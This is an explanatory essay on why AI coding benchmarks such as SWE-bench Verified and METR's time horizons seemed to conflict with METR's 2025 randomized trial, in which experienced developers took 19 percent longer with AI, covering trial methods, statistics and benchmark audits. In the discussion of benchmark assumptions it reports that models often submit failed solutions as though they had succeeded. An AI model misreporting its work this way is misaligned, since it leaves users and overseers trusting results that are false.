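# Why AI coding benchmarks looked strong when a 2025 randomized trial found developers slower

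## Two measurements that seem to contradict each other

AI coding benchmarks measure how often an AI model can complete tasks from a fixed set of programming problems on its own. Productivity trials measure how long people take to finish their work when they are allowed to use such a model. In the first half of 2025, the two methods gave results that seemed to conflict.

AI models did well on coding benchmarks in early 2025. The best could resolve 40 to 52 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified without human help, according to *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. The benchmark consists of 500 real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, from open-source Python projects. METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is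 predicted to complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure, and METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 estimates a time horizon of about one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran in the same months with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers worked on 246 issues in projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each issue to allow or forbid AI. They took 19 percent longer on the issues where they could use it. They mostly used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were at least as strong as the models with the good scores. METR later wrote that the slowdown had surprised its staff and other experts, at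 least partly because of the SWE-bench numbers.

Models have since far exceeded all of these figures. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But using a newer score to estimate how much work a model will save requires the same conversion, which researchers have examined most closely for early 2025.

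### One bug, from report to merge

Open-source developers keep a project's code and other files in a public repository. Becker and colleagues use an example from pandas, a popular Python package, to explain how work on a repository proceeds. Someone had filed an issue reporting that the function that computes correlations was returning values well above 1, though a correlation can't exceed 1.

On March 20, 2025, contributor j-hendricks (2025) opened a pull request (PR), *BUG: Clip corr edge cases between -1.0 and 1.0*. A PR is a proposed code change submitted for review before it is accepted. This one kept the function's result between −1 and 1 and added a test, a short program that runs the function and fails if the result falls outside those bounds.

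A maintainer, one of the developers who decide which changes the project accepts, reviewed the fix and asked whether a related function for rank correlations needed it too. The contributor explained that it didn't, because that function ranks the data first and so never divides by a number close to zero. The maintainer then asked for an entry in the release notes. The contributor wrote one under "Notable Bug Fixes", but the maintainer wanted a single line in a different section. On March 25, with all 42 automatic checks passing, the maintainer merged the change into pandas.

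About a week later another developer noticed that pandas was now computing some covariances wrongly. In a small table with a missing value, variances that should have been about 2.3 and 13 both came out as exactly 1. The new limit applied to covariances as well as correlations, and the maintainer asked for a follow-up pull request.

Researchers can grade work like this in two ways. Algorithmic scoring, which SWE-bench Verified uses, grades code automatically, usually by running tests. According to Anthropic's account of running the benchmark, the model gets the issue and a copy of the repository from just before the fix, and the graders then run hidden tests from the pull request that closed the issue. In holistic scoring, a person judges whether the whole change is mergeable, meaning good enough for the project to accept without substantial further work. That judgement covers tests, documentation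 and style as well as whether the code works. METR gives documentation as an example of something that tests can't easily grade, since it is free-form prose.

Suppose someone had turned the pandas issue into a benchmark task. A model that forced the correlation into bounds would pass the contributor's test, and its score would be the same whether or not it wrote the release note. The covariance bug wouldn't have lowered the score either, given that all 42 checks passed with the bug in place. (The human reviewer missed it too, so holistic scoring is no guarantee.)

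Tests can also be too strict. Anthropic found cases where a model's solution fixed the problem but failed the original tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that contributors write these tests to validate one specific change, so a different but valid solution can fail them. An algorithmic score can therefore overestimate or underestimate how much of a model's work is mergeable.

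### Success rates and time saved

A benchmark score estimates a probability, namely how often a model working alone will produce code that passes. The trial estimates a change in how long people take. Becker and colleagues define it as

$$S = \frac{E[\text{completion time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{completion time with AI disallowed}]} - 1$$

where $E$ stands for the average. The time in question is the developer's own active working time up to the point where the change is mergeable. It includes any rework after review but not the days spent waiting for a reviewer. Notice also that $S$ compares permission to use AI with no permission. A developer who had permission and ignored the AI still counts on the AI side.

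The time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person, but it is easy to mistake for a measure of time saved because it is given in hours. It doesn't measure how long the model takes, and METR notes that models are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. It also includes no information about the developer who has to use the result. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) says that to turn a horizon into a speedup, a researcher would need to know how much time a person spends prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code by hand. Collecting that data requires screen recordings or detailed logs from the code editor.

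So the two results can both be true. A model could solve half of all issues alone and still save developers no time, if checking its work took as long as doing it themselves. A model could also save them time by finding the right file, even if it never finished an issue.

There is a smaller trap in the word "speedup". As Becker and colleagues admit in a footnote, speedup and slowdown properly refer to rates, while $S$ is a change in time. The conversion is

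$$\text{speed ratio} = \frac{1}{1+S}$$

With $S$ = +19 percent, developers worked at 1/1.19, or 0.84 times, their normal speed. In a later trial the returning developers had an estimated $S$ of −18 percent, which is 1/0.82, or 1.22 times normal speed. METR (2026) considers that later estimate unreliable, mainly because developers who did not want to work without AI stayed away. The same formula puts the forecasts on one scale with the measurements:

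| | Change in completion time | Speed ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Early-2025 trial, measured | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) | 0.84 (0.72 to 0.98) |
| Developers' forecast before the work | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate after the work | −20% | 1.25 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Later trial, returning developers | −18% (interval −38% to +9%) | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |

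The speed ratios for the forecasts are approximate, because converting an average forecast to a ratio gives a different result from averaging the individual ratios. If one expert predicts no change in time and another predicts half the time, the average change is −25 percent, which converts to a ratio of 1.33. But their individual ratios are 1 and 2, which average 1.5.

### From "solves half" to "halves the work"

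The trial's result looks strange because the benchmarks imply that AI should cut developers' time roughly in half. If 100 issues would each take a developer an hour, a model with a one-hour time horizon would solve 50 of them. The developer would spend a few minutes handing out tasks and do the other 50 by hand, finishing in a little over 50 hours instead of 100. $S$ should therefore be close to −50 percent. The SWE-bench scores imply a similar saving of 40 to 52 percent.

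At the rate the trial measured, those 100 hours of work took 119. The gap between 50 and 119 needs explaining, but it is rough, partly because the trial's issues took two hours on average and a model with a one-hour horizon should solve fewer than half of those.

The inference rests on five assumptions, and the experiments that followed the trial test them, some more directly than others.

1. Code that passes the tests is finished. In the pandas case it wasn't: the maintainer still wanted a release note, and then wanted it somewhere else. If a developer has to bring every passing solution up to the project's standards, each "solved" issue still costs human time.

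2. Failures cost nothing to detect. Benchmark graders have the hidden tests and find out at once which half of the solutions failed. A developer facing a fresh issue has no such tests, because whoever fixes the issue usually writes them. The model's own report is a poor substitute. Anthropic observed that models often submit failed solutions as though they had succeeded. For work that is hard to check and where errors are costly, METR suggests that a model may need to succeed 98 percent of the time or more before handing the work over is worthwhile.

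3. An hour means the same thing on both sides. METR's task lengths mostly come from baseliners, skilled people whom it pays to do the benchmark tasks so that it knows how long they take. They start with little or no knowledge of the code. The trial's developers had worked on their repositories for five years on average. When Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own issues to both kinds of people, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. At that rate a contractor's hour is somewhere between three and twelve minutes of a maintainer's time.

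4. The tasks are alike. Benchmark builders choose self-contained, clearly specified tasks, since those are the ones that tests can grade. The trial's developers brought whatever they wanted to get done, in repositories that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Kwa and colleagues found that, for tasks of equal length, models do worse on "messier" ones.

5. The AI is equally well set up. A benchmark score belongs to a model plus its scaffold, the software that lets the model read files, run commands and work in steps. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resolved 49 percent of SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's scaffold and 38 percent on the HAL team's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports a significant rise in scores after the group, which runs its own benchmark evaluations, upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits in February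 2026. The trial's developers mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, where an ordinary request draws at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) of output from the model. Many of Anthropic's successful benchmark runs used more than 100,000 tokens, though that count probably includes text the model read.

Even if all five assumptions fail badly, that wouldn't obviously explain why tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. It would explain why the saving might shrink from 50 percent to nothing. Becker and colleagues point out that one might expect no slowdown, because the developers were free not to use the AI, and a developer who wants to be fast and sees that the tool is slowing them down should stop using it. A slowdown therefore needs a further explanation, such as developers misjudging the tool or caring about something besides speed. There is direct evidence of misjudgement,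 since the developers still believed after the trial that AI had cut their time by 20 percent.

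## The 2025 randomized trial

The 16 experienced developers in METR's trial believed AI was saving them time, but their recorded times suggested it was slowing them down. This mismatch is a reason to suspect the measurement first, but the trial withstands most objections. The few remaining ones mostly limit how far the 19 percent slowdown applies beyond the trial.

### How METR ran it

METR recruited through its own contacts and by searching GitHub, a site that hosts open-source projects, for active contributors to popular repositories. Becker and colleagues report that 51 people filled out a first survey. METR narrowed them to about 20 who had contributed heavily to their repository and had time to take part, and several of those left early. It also excluded the work of three developers, two because their projects had stopped development and one for widespread cheating. The 16 who remained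 typically had over ten years' experience as software engineers and had made an average of 1,500 commits (saved sets of changes) to the repository they worked on.

The developers' 14 repositories included scikit-learn, a Python package for machine learning, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average repository was about ten years old. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

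Each developer first listed the issues they wanted to work on. METR asked them to break long issues into pieces of two hours or less where they could. For every issue, the developer forecast how long it would take with AI and how long it would take without. After the developer made both forecasts, METR simulated a coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on that issue.

One of the issues came from stdlib, a JavaScript library. Its function for splitting text into sentences treated the extra exclamation marks in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as separate sentences. The developer forecast that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The issue was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and the developer finished in 24 minutes, with no further work needed after review.

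The unit of work in METR's trial was a task listed before randomization, which guards against a problem in studies that count lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, because it may write wordier code or lead people to split one change into three.

The developers could use any AI tool on AI-allowed issues. On the others they had to avoid all generative AI, including language-model autocomplete, but could still use search engines. METR gave them Cursor Pro subscriptions and trained each of them in a 30-minute call. By the end of the call they could prompt Cursor's agent to change a file in their own repository, accept the change and undo it. Before the study, 93 percent of them had used tools like ChatGPT, but only 44 percent had used Cursor. They did most of the work in February and March 2025.

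The developers recorded their screens as they worked. After each issue they reported how long they had spent before opening the pull request and how long they had spent on changes after review. They completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. (A fair coin produces a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.)

Few earlier studies had combined these features. In *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, the programmer Goedecke praises the trial for using current tools, real tasks and large codebases, where a model can't take in all the code at once and has to search for the relevant parts.

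### From completion times to 19 percent

Becker and colleagues fit the following equation to the completion times by ordinary least squares, the standard method of linear regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta \, \text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

$T_i$ is the time issue $i$ took, and $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. $\hat{T}_i$ is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what the equation doesn't explain. The constants $\alpha$ and $\delta$ relate forecasts to actual times.

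The coefficient that matters is $\beta$. Because the equation is in logarithms, adding $\beta$ to the log of the time is the same as multiplying the time by $e^{\beta}$. The change in completion time is therefore

$$S = e^{\beta} - 1$$

The estimate of $\beta$ is about 0.174, and $e^{0.174}$ is 1.19, which gives the 19 percent. The standard error is about 0.079. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 0.02 to 0.33, or +2 to +39 percent. The interval reaches further above 19 than below it because it is symmetric only on the log scale.

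Logarithms suit these data because the issues took from minutes to hours, and without them a few very long issues would dominate the result. The equation includes the developers' forecast because it is a good guide to difficulty. For issues without AI, the forecast's correlation with the actual time was 0.59. Accounting for difficulty removes a lot of noise, and it can't introduce a bias because the developers made their forecasts before they knew which issues would allow AI.

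Simply comparing the average time with AI allowed to the average time without it gives a larger slowdown, 34 percent. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in the random assignment. The developers had forecast that, without AI, issues in the AI-allowed group would take 116 minutes on average, compared with 106 minutes for the other group. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size ($p$ = 0.28), but the imbalance means the AI-allowed issues were probably somewhat harder to begin with.

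As a rough correction, dividing 1.34 by 116/106 lowers the slowdown to about 22 percent. The last few points of difference probably come from the logarithms, which give very long issues less weight than an ordinary average does. The headline figure is therefore the more conservative of the two.

### What everyone expected

The developers' forecast of a 24 percent saving comes from their average predictions of about 112 minutes per issue without AI and 85 minutes with it. At the end of the study, METR asked each developer how much AI had changed their speed, as a single number where 2 meant twice as fast and 0.5 half as fast. METR weighted the answers by how many issues each developer had completed to get their estimate afterward of a 20 percent saving.

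While the trial was still running, METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result. It described the design to them, listed the repositories and paid them for accuracy. Most could earn up to $50, minus a penalty that grew with the square of their error. Both groups predicted time savings of nearly 40 percent, even though METR had given them a preliminary figure that understated the developers' experience with Cursor, putting the share who had used it at 25 percent.

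The evidence that people overestimated AI is stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The trial's estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, and about five from the 20 percent saving that the developers believed in, ignoring the uncertainty in their average. METR (2025) made the same point when explaining its choice of headline. It considered leading with "Developers Overestimate Speedup", and it expected the gap in expectations to carry over to more settings than the 19 percent slowdown would. It led with the slowdown because it was confident in the measurement, and because the result was in some tension with its own work on time horizons, so playing it down would have meant trusting its own view of AI over its data.

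The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed, but their forecasts tracked which issues would take longer. They also had some idea of where AI would help. On the third of issues where they forecast the largest savings, Becker and colleagues found no slowdown, though the trial is too small for subgroup results like this to be more than suggestive.

Developers may have misjudged AI's effect on their speed partly because nobody did the same issue twice. A developer who spent 70 minutes on a bug with AI had no record of how long that bug would have taken without it. Goedecke guesses that working with AI feels faster because it takes less mental effort and leaves room for other things. After the study, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor, which fits that guess, but people who wrongly believed that Cursor was saving them time would have kept it too.

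### Objections that the data can answer

Newman (2025), in *Not So Fast*, worked through a list of possible flaws in the trial after getting early access to the paper and questioning its authors. Many of the flaws would leave traces in the data, and Becker and colleagues looked for them by recalculating the slowdown in different ways:

| Calculation | Change in completion time |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | +19% |
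| Without 25 early issues that METR randomized by a different method | +20% |
| Extreme assumptions about missing review times | +14% and +23% |
| Issues with screen recordings, using self-reported times | +24% |
| The same issues, using the length of the recordings | +25% |
| Developers who used similar editors with and without AI | +24% |
| Developers who left no AI-disallowed issue unfinished | +42% |
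| Developers who left no issue unfinished at all | +21% |

The developers reported their own times, so they could have misremembered or rounded in a way that favoured one condition. Times taken from the recordings agree with the self-reports to within a percentage point. The two measures may not be fully independent, since a developer could have read the time off the recording, but a large memory error would have shown up. According to Newman, the result is also similar when the analysis uses only the time before review.

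When the study ended, 27 issues hadn't been reviewed, so nobody knew how long the work after review would take. For these issues, Becker and colleagues used the average for each condition, which was 15 minutes with AI and 9 without. To test how much this choice mattered, they then assumed an hour for every unreviewed issue in one condition and no time in the other, and then the reverse. Neither assumption came close to removing the slowdown.

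Dropped issues don't appear to explain the slowdown. If developers had abandoned the hardest issues when they couldn't use AI, the remaining no-AI issues would have been easier, making AI look slow by comparison. The developers had committed to finishing every issue but left 13 undone, seven without AI and six with it. The slowdown was no smaller among developers who finished all their no-AI issues.

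The developers also deliberately dropped another 24 issues, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. The evidence that the AI rule played no part is weaker here. It rests on what the developers told METR and on a manual review by METR's staff, who agreed. Becker and colleagues don't report how many of the dropped issues were in each condition, which would have been more convincing.

METR labelled a sample of the recordings and found AI use in three of 54 issues where it was forbidden. In 16 percent of the AI-allowed recordings, the developer didn't prompt a model at all. Both behaviors make the two conditions more alike, so they would pull the estimate toward zero and can't easily produce a slowdown.

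METR fixed the list of issues in advance, but an issue can leave room for interpretation, so developers may have taken longer with AI because they did a more thorough job. They did add 47 percent more lines of code per hour of forecast work. That difference could be chance ($p$ = 0.16), and line counts are very noisy because some files are generated automatically. The authors told Newman that they had compared the work by hand and seen only a slight tendency toward more tests and comments. The developers who said that AI had expanded their work were also slowed down less than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if extra work caused the slowdown. That comparison relies on developers noticing their own habits, so it isn't a complete answer, but extra work looks unlikely to explain most of the 19 percent slowdown.

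Becker and colleagues tried four other statistical estimators, including the simple ratio of averages and a regression with a separate baseline for each developer. All four showed a slowdown.

### Objections that survive

The trial had only 16 developers. METR's main defence is that it randomized issues rather than people, so each developer worked under both conditions and a fast developer speeds up both averages. This protects the comparison, but the 246 issues are not independent observations, because issues worked on by the same developer resemble each other. The number of issues per developer also ranged from 2 to 28.

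METR has published the data, and Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, suggests analysing them with a hierarchical model, which lets each developer have their own typical speed and perhaps their own response to AI. Becker and colleagues tried two related methods. Standard errors that allow for similarity among each developer's issues were about the same. When they resampled developers first and then issues, the interval became somewhat wider. Because the interval's lower limit was +2 percent, a small widening would be enough to include zero.

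The larger problem is generalizing the result. METR didn't draw the developers at random from any population, and the interval doesn't measure how much the result would change with other people, projects or tools. METR estimated that a quarter of the 16 developers were faster with AI, so a different 16 could plausibly have produced a different average.

METR paid the developers by the hour, so they earned more if they took longer. Becker and colleagues considered paying a bonus for each finished issue instead, but rejected it because developers might have cut corners or split their work into smaller pieces. The researchers expect that hourly pay made little difference. It applied equally with and without AI, so dawdling in general would have lengthened the work in both conditions. To create a slowdown, the pay would have had to encourage dawdling specifically with AI, for example by making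 developers more willing to wait for a model's output. That is possible, but METR didn't vary the pay within the trial, so it couldn't test this directly.

**Everyone knew when AI was allowed**, because there is no placebo for a coding assistant. Newman raises the possibility that developers worked extra hard on the no-AI issues to beat the machine, a "John Henry effect" named after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. One would expect this effect to fade as the novelty wore off, but Newman reports that it didn't. This is evidence against a burst of early enthusiasm, but not against a motive that lasted for the whole study.

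Awareness could also have had the opposite effect, making people use AI more than they normally would. METR told the developers to use it only as much as they found helpful, but several said afterwards that being in the experiment had sometimes led them to overuse it. According to Newman, developers who said they had used AI as normal accounted for only 70 of the 246 issues. Those who described themselves as experimenting with AI accounted for 119, and those who said they used it as much as possible accounted for 57. The normal users were slowed down less, but AI didn't speed them up. Becker and colleagues call the effect of overuse unclear, though it may well account for some of the 19 percent slowdown.

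METR assigned issues in batches and let developers do them in any order. A developer who did the no-AI issues while fresh and left the AI-allowed ones for the evening would record longer times with AI even if it helped. None of the developers reported doing this, but METR couldn't see their whole working day, and Becker and colleagues say they can't rule it out. The regression also treats each issue's time as independent of the others, although finishing one issue can make the next one easier or leave the developer tired. METR could have dealt with the first problem by randomizing the order as well, but that would have interfered more with how people normally work.

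**Some developers and tasks never entered the trial.** The first version of the paper, from July 2025, considered 20 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. In a revision, Becker and colleagues added the possibility that people who rely heavily on AI had declined to take part because they would lose it on half their work. Nobody raised this concern during recruitment, but one participant said afterwards that they probably wouldn't join another such study for that reason.

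The same thing can happen with tasks. Ruby Bloom, one of the 16 developers, kept some work out of the study because it seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Bloom also left out large, open-ended projects, which were harder to write up as issues, though AI might have helped more with them. Other participants told METR they had submitted normal work, but one described it as a sample "from the small end".

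Randomization can't correct for this, because the developers made these choices before the random assignment. The 19 percent slowdown is still a fair estimate for the issues they submitted, but it may be wrong for their work as a whole. If AI halved the time for the kind of work they held back, and that work made up just over a quarter of the total, the time saved would cancel out the 19 percent slowdown on the rest. Nobody measured the real share in this trial. When METR repeated the experiment with later tools, withholding tasks had become common enough to undermine the new estimate.

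### What the authors don't claim

Becker and colleagues included a table of conclusions that readers shouldn't draw from their evidence. They don't claim that AI fails to speed up most software developers, because they don't claim that their participants were typical, and they make no claim about work outside software. They allow that the same models might have saved these developers time with better prompting and scaffolds, or after much more practice. They also don't predict that later models would slow down the same people. They write that their results are consistent with AI giving a substantial speedup on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

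The researchers consider the slowdown some evidence that AI is less capable in real work than common benchmark scores suggest.

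## What a SWE-bench Verified score certifies

One possible reason the SWE-bench Verified scores conflict with the trial is that they were inaccurate even as a measure of performance on the benchmark's own tasks. Researchers have since audited the benchmark extensively and found some faults that raise scores and others that lower them.

### How a pull request becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the original benchmark, *SWE-bench*, from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix and dropped any pull request where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

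Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task. OpenAI discarded a task if even one reviewer found the issue seriously unclear, thought the tests would reject valid solutions, or flagged another major problem. That removed 68 percent of the reviewed tasks, and OpenAI picked the 500 Verified tasks from the rest.

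The main example in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is one of the 500 tasks, taken from Django, a framework for building websites. To resolve the issue, Django had to be changed to pass the user's password to the command-line client for PostgreSQL, a database, through an environment variable, a named piece of text that one program hands to another when launching it. The task's golden patch, the fix written by a human developer, converts the password to text and stores it in the variable. The developer's test supplies the password "secret" and checks that the variable contains "secret".

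A model attempting this task sees only the issue and the old code. Once it has submitted its changes, the grader runs two groups of tests:

- FAIL_TO_PASS tests, like the one with "secret", fail on the old code and pass with the golden patch. They check that the model fixed the issue.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the golden patch. They check that the model didn't break anything else.

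The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

### Mostly short bug fixes

The benchmark's tasks are much smaller than the trial's. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, reports that 87 percent of the benchmark's tasks are bug fixes. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39 percent of the tasks and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52 percent. The reference solutions for the shorter group change five lines of code on average, and those for the longer group change 14.

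| | SWE-bench Verified | METR's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 246 |
| Projects | 12, all in Python; nearly half the tasks are from Django | 14, in several languages |
| Time per task | 91% under an hour (estimated) | about two hours on average (measured) |
| Average size of codebase | 438,000 lines without tests (full SWE-bench) | 1.1 million lines |
| Source of tasks | Merged pull requests, filtered for clear issues and usable tests | Developers' own lists of upcoming work |

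The two times aren't fully comparable. The reviewers estimated only the time to decide on a solution and write it, while the trial also counted documentation and changes after review. The estimates also look too low. Brand and Denain mention that METR had engineers do four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. But four tasks is a very small sample, and Brand and Denain couldn't tell how well the engineers knew the code.

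A model could score 91 percent on SWE-bench Verified without solving any task that the reviewers expected to take over an hour. A score of 50 percent is therefore very little evidence of how well a model handles two-hour issues.

The filtering explains much of this. Requiring a pull request to include tests favours small, isolated bugs, and the reviewers then removed issues that were hard to understand without more context. The trial had no such filter, though METR asked developers to split up long issues. The benchmark and the trial share some code, since both include scikit-learn.

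### Tests that accept wrong fixes

In the Django task, 25 of the passing patches left out the conversion to text. They work for a text password such as "secret" but crash if someone has entered their password as a number, a case the test doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. A reviewer could have fixed this mistake with one comment, but other mistakes are worse. In SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, a check for imaginary coordinates was rejecting ordinary points when automatic evaluation was off. One AI tool's patch switched off the check in that situation, so SymPy would accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

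The SymPy example comes from *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025), the most relevant audit here because it covers tools from about the time of the trial. The three tools scored between 53 and 62 percent. The grader runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so Wang and colleagues first ran each project's other tests. About 7.8 percent of the patches that had passed the grader failed those other tests.

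They then had a language model write new tests to compare the behavior of each passing patch with that of the golden patch, and found differences for 29.6 percent of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51 because the issues didn't specify what should happen. From this they estimate that 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong, which had inflated the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average.

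That estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise the error rate to about 31 percent and the inflation to about 18 points. The true figures are presumably in between, and probably nearer the low end, because many of the undecided patches were reasonable ways to handle what the issue left open.

Later audits give a similar range. Yu and colleagues generated plausible but wrong versions of the golden patch and wrote stricter tests to catch them. These tests rejected 20 percent of the passing patches from the 30 best systems at the end of 2025, and the top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rejected only 7.6 percent of the passing patches from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a patch as wrong only if it violated something the issue required, and they argue that tests written from the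 golden patch can penalize harmless differences. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier audit, had found inadequate tests in just 26 of the 500 tasks, so the count also depends on how thoroughly the auditors search.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

Tests that are too strict make scores too low. OpenAI's reviewers were supposed to have removed them, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many remained. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them:

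- In 35.5 percent, the tests insisted on details of the implementation. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a code checker, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a model that solves the problem but names its function differently gets an import error and fails.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the issue hadn't asked for. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues at once. The model sees only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
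- The other 5.1 percent had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500. Brand and Denain had earlier estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the benchmark's tasks were invalid, based on 40 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved.

Overly strict tests probably lowered the score of a model that got 50 percent by less than 16 points. If the model would have written valid fixes for half of the 82 faulty tasks, the strict tests lowered its score by at most eight points. The weak tests added about the same amount, according to Wang and colleagues' main estimate.

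### Solutions in the training data

Models are trained on public code, and every golden patch in the benchmark is public. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test whether its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue and the exact fix when given only a task's ID number.

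Memorization can also help a model pass an unfair test. One Django task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning included the fact that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI considered this task almost impossible, along with 30 others that the model solved.

These examples don't show how much memorization raises scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured something close to that by disguising the projects. They consistently renamed files, classes and functions, reworded the issues and rearranged some of the code, without changing what the software did. Three models' scores on the full benchmark fell by 6.0 to 11.2 points. A fourth model's score fell by 14.4 points, but it was tested on 300 tasks that the researchers had picked for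 signs of leakage.

The disguise might have made the code harder to work with. To check, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks newer than one of the models, and that model's score didn't change. This is only weak evidence that the disguise didn't make the code harder, because the model solved just 19 of those tasks with or without it.

Some of the lost points may also reflect useful knowledge. A model that knows Django's code is better at fixing it, and a model that knows scikit-learn's code would have the same advantage when helping a scikit-learn developer in the trial. Chen and colleagues also tested newer models than the trial used, but there is some evidence of the same problem in 2025. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76 percent of the time for the benchmark, compared with up to 53 percent for outside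 code.

### Scores before and after OpenAI dropped the benchmark

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers stop too. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected models' exposure to the tasks during training.

| Date | System | Score | Source |
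|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, best open-source scaffold tested | 33.2% | OpenAI |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% (70.2% with a custom scaffold) | Brand and Denain |
| August 2025 | Best reported | 74.9% | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Best reported | 80.9% | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, medium reasoning effort, simple scaffold | 80.5% (74.4% after the audit) | Yao and colleagues |

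A better scaffold or more reasoning might well raise the October 2026 result, which was not an attempt at a record. The early-2025 score is above the 40 to 52 percent that METR gives for the period. Since the trial's developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the higher score increases the conflict between the benchmark and the trial.

OpenAI's reasons for dropping the benchmark apply much less to early 2025. A model that scores 80.9 percent has only about 95 tasks left to solve, so 82 faulty tasks matter a great deal, whereas a model that scores 50 percent has 250 left, most of them sound. The measured faults can't easily explain a rise as large as the one from 33 to 62 percent.

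OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. The best score on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench Pro too, estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) presents a cleaned-up version that repairs or removes 480 of the 731 tasks. Other developers still use SWE-bench Verified, with adjustments. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's headline score excludes tasks that its model may have memorized.

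### How much the faults could explain

Suppose a developer has 100 one-hour issues and a model that scores 50 percent. Going by the score, the model should cut the work to a little over 50 hours. If the work instead took 19 percent longer, as in the trial, it would take 119 hours.

Correcting for weak tests lowers the score by 5 to 15 points, and correcting for memorization lowers it by perhaps another 6 to 11. Correcting for overly strict tests adds back up to 8. In the worst case, with the largest deductions and nothing added back, the model solves about 24 of the 100 issues and the developer needs 76 hours. This estimate is rough because the memorization figures come from later models and the same task can have more than one fault. But it suggests that the benchmark's internal faults explain well under half of the gap between 50 and 119 hours.

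They can't explain the slowdown at all. If the model solved nothing and cost no time, the developer would still finish in 100 hours.

The mix of tasks could matter more than all three faults combined. A model could legitimately score 50 percent and still fail every issue that takes as long as the average issue in the trial. Even for short issues, the score does not measure whether maintainers would merge a correct patch without more work.

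## How task time horizons are measured

SWE-bench Verified has too few long tasks to show how a model's success rate changes as tasks get longer. METR designed the time horizon to measure this. Kwa and colleagues timed people on 170 tasks that took from about a second to about 30 hours, ran AI models on the same tasks, and calculated each model's horizon from the results.

### Timing people, then models

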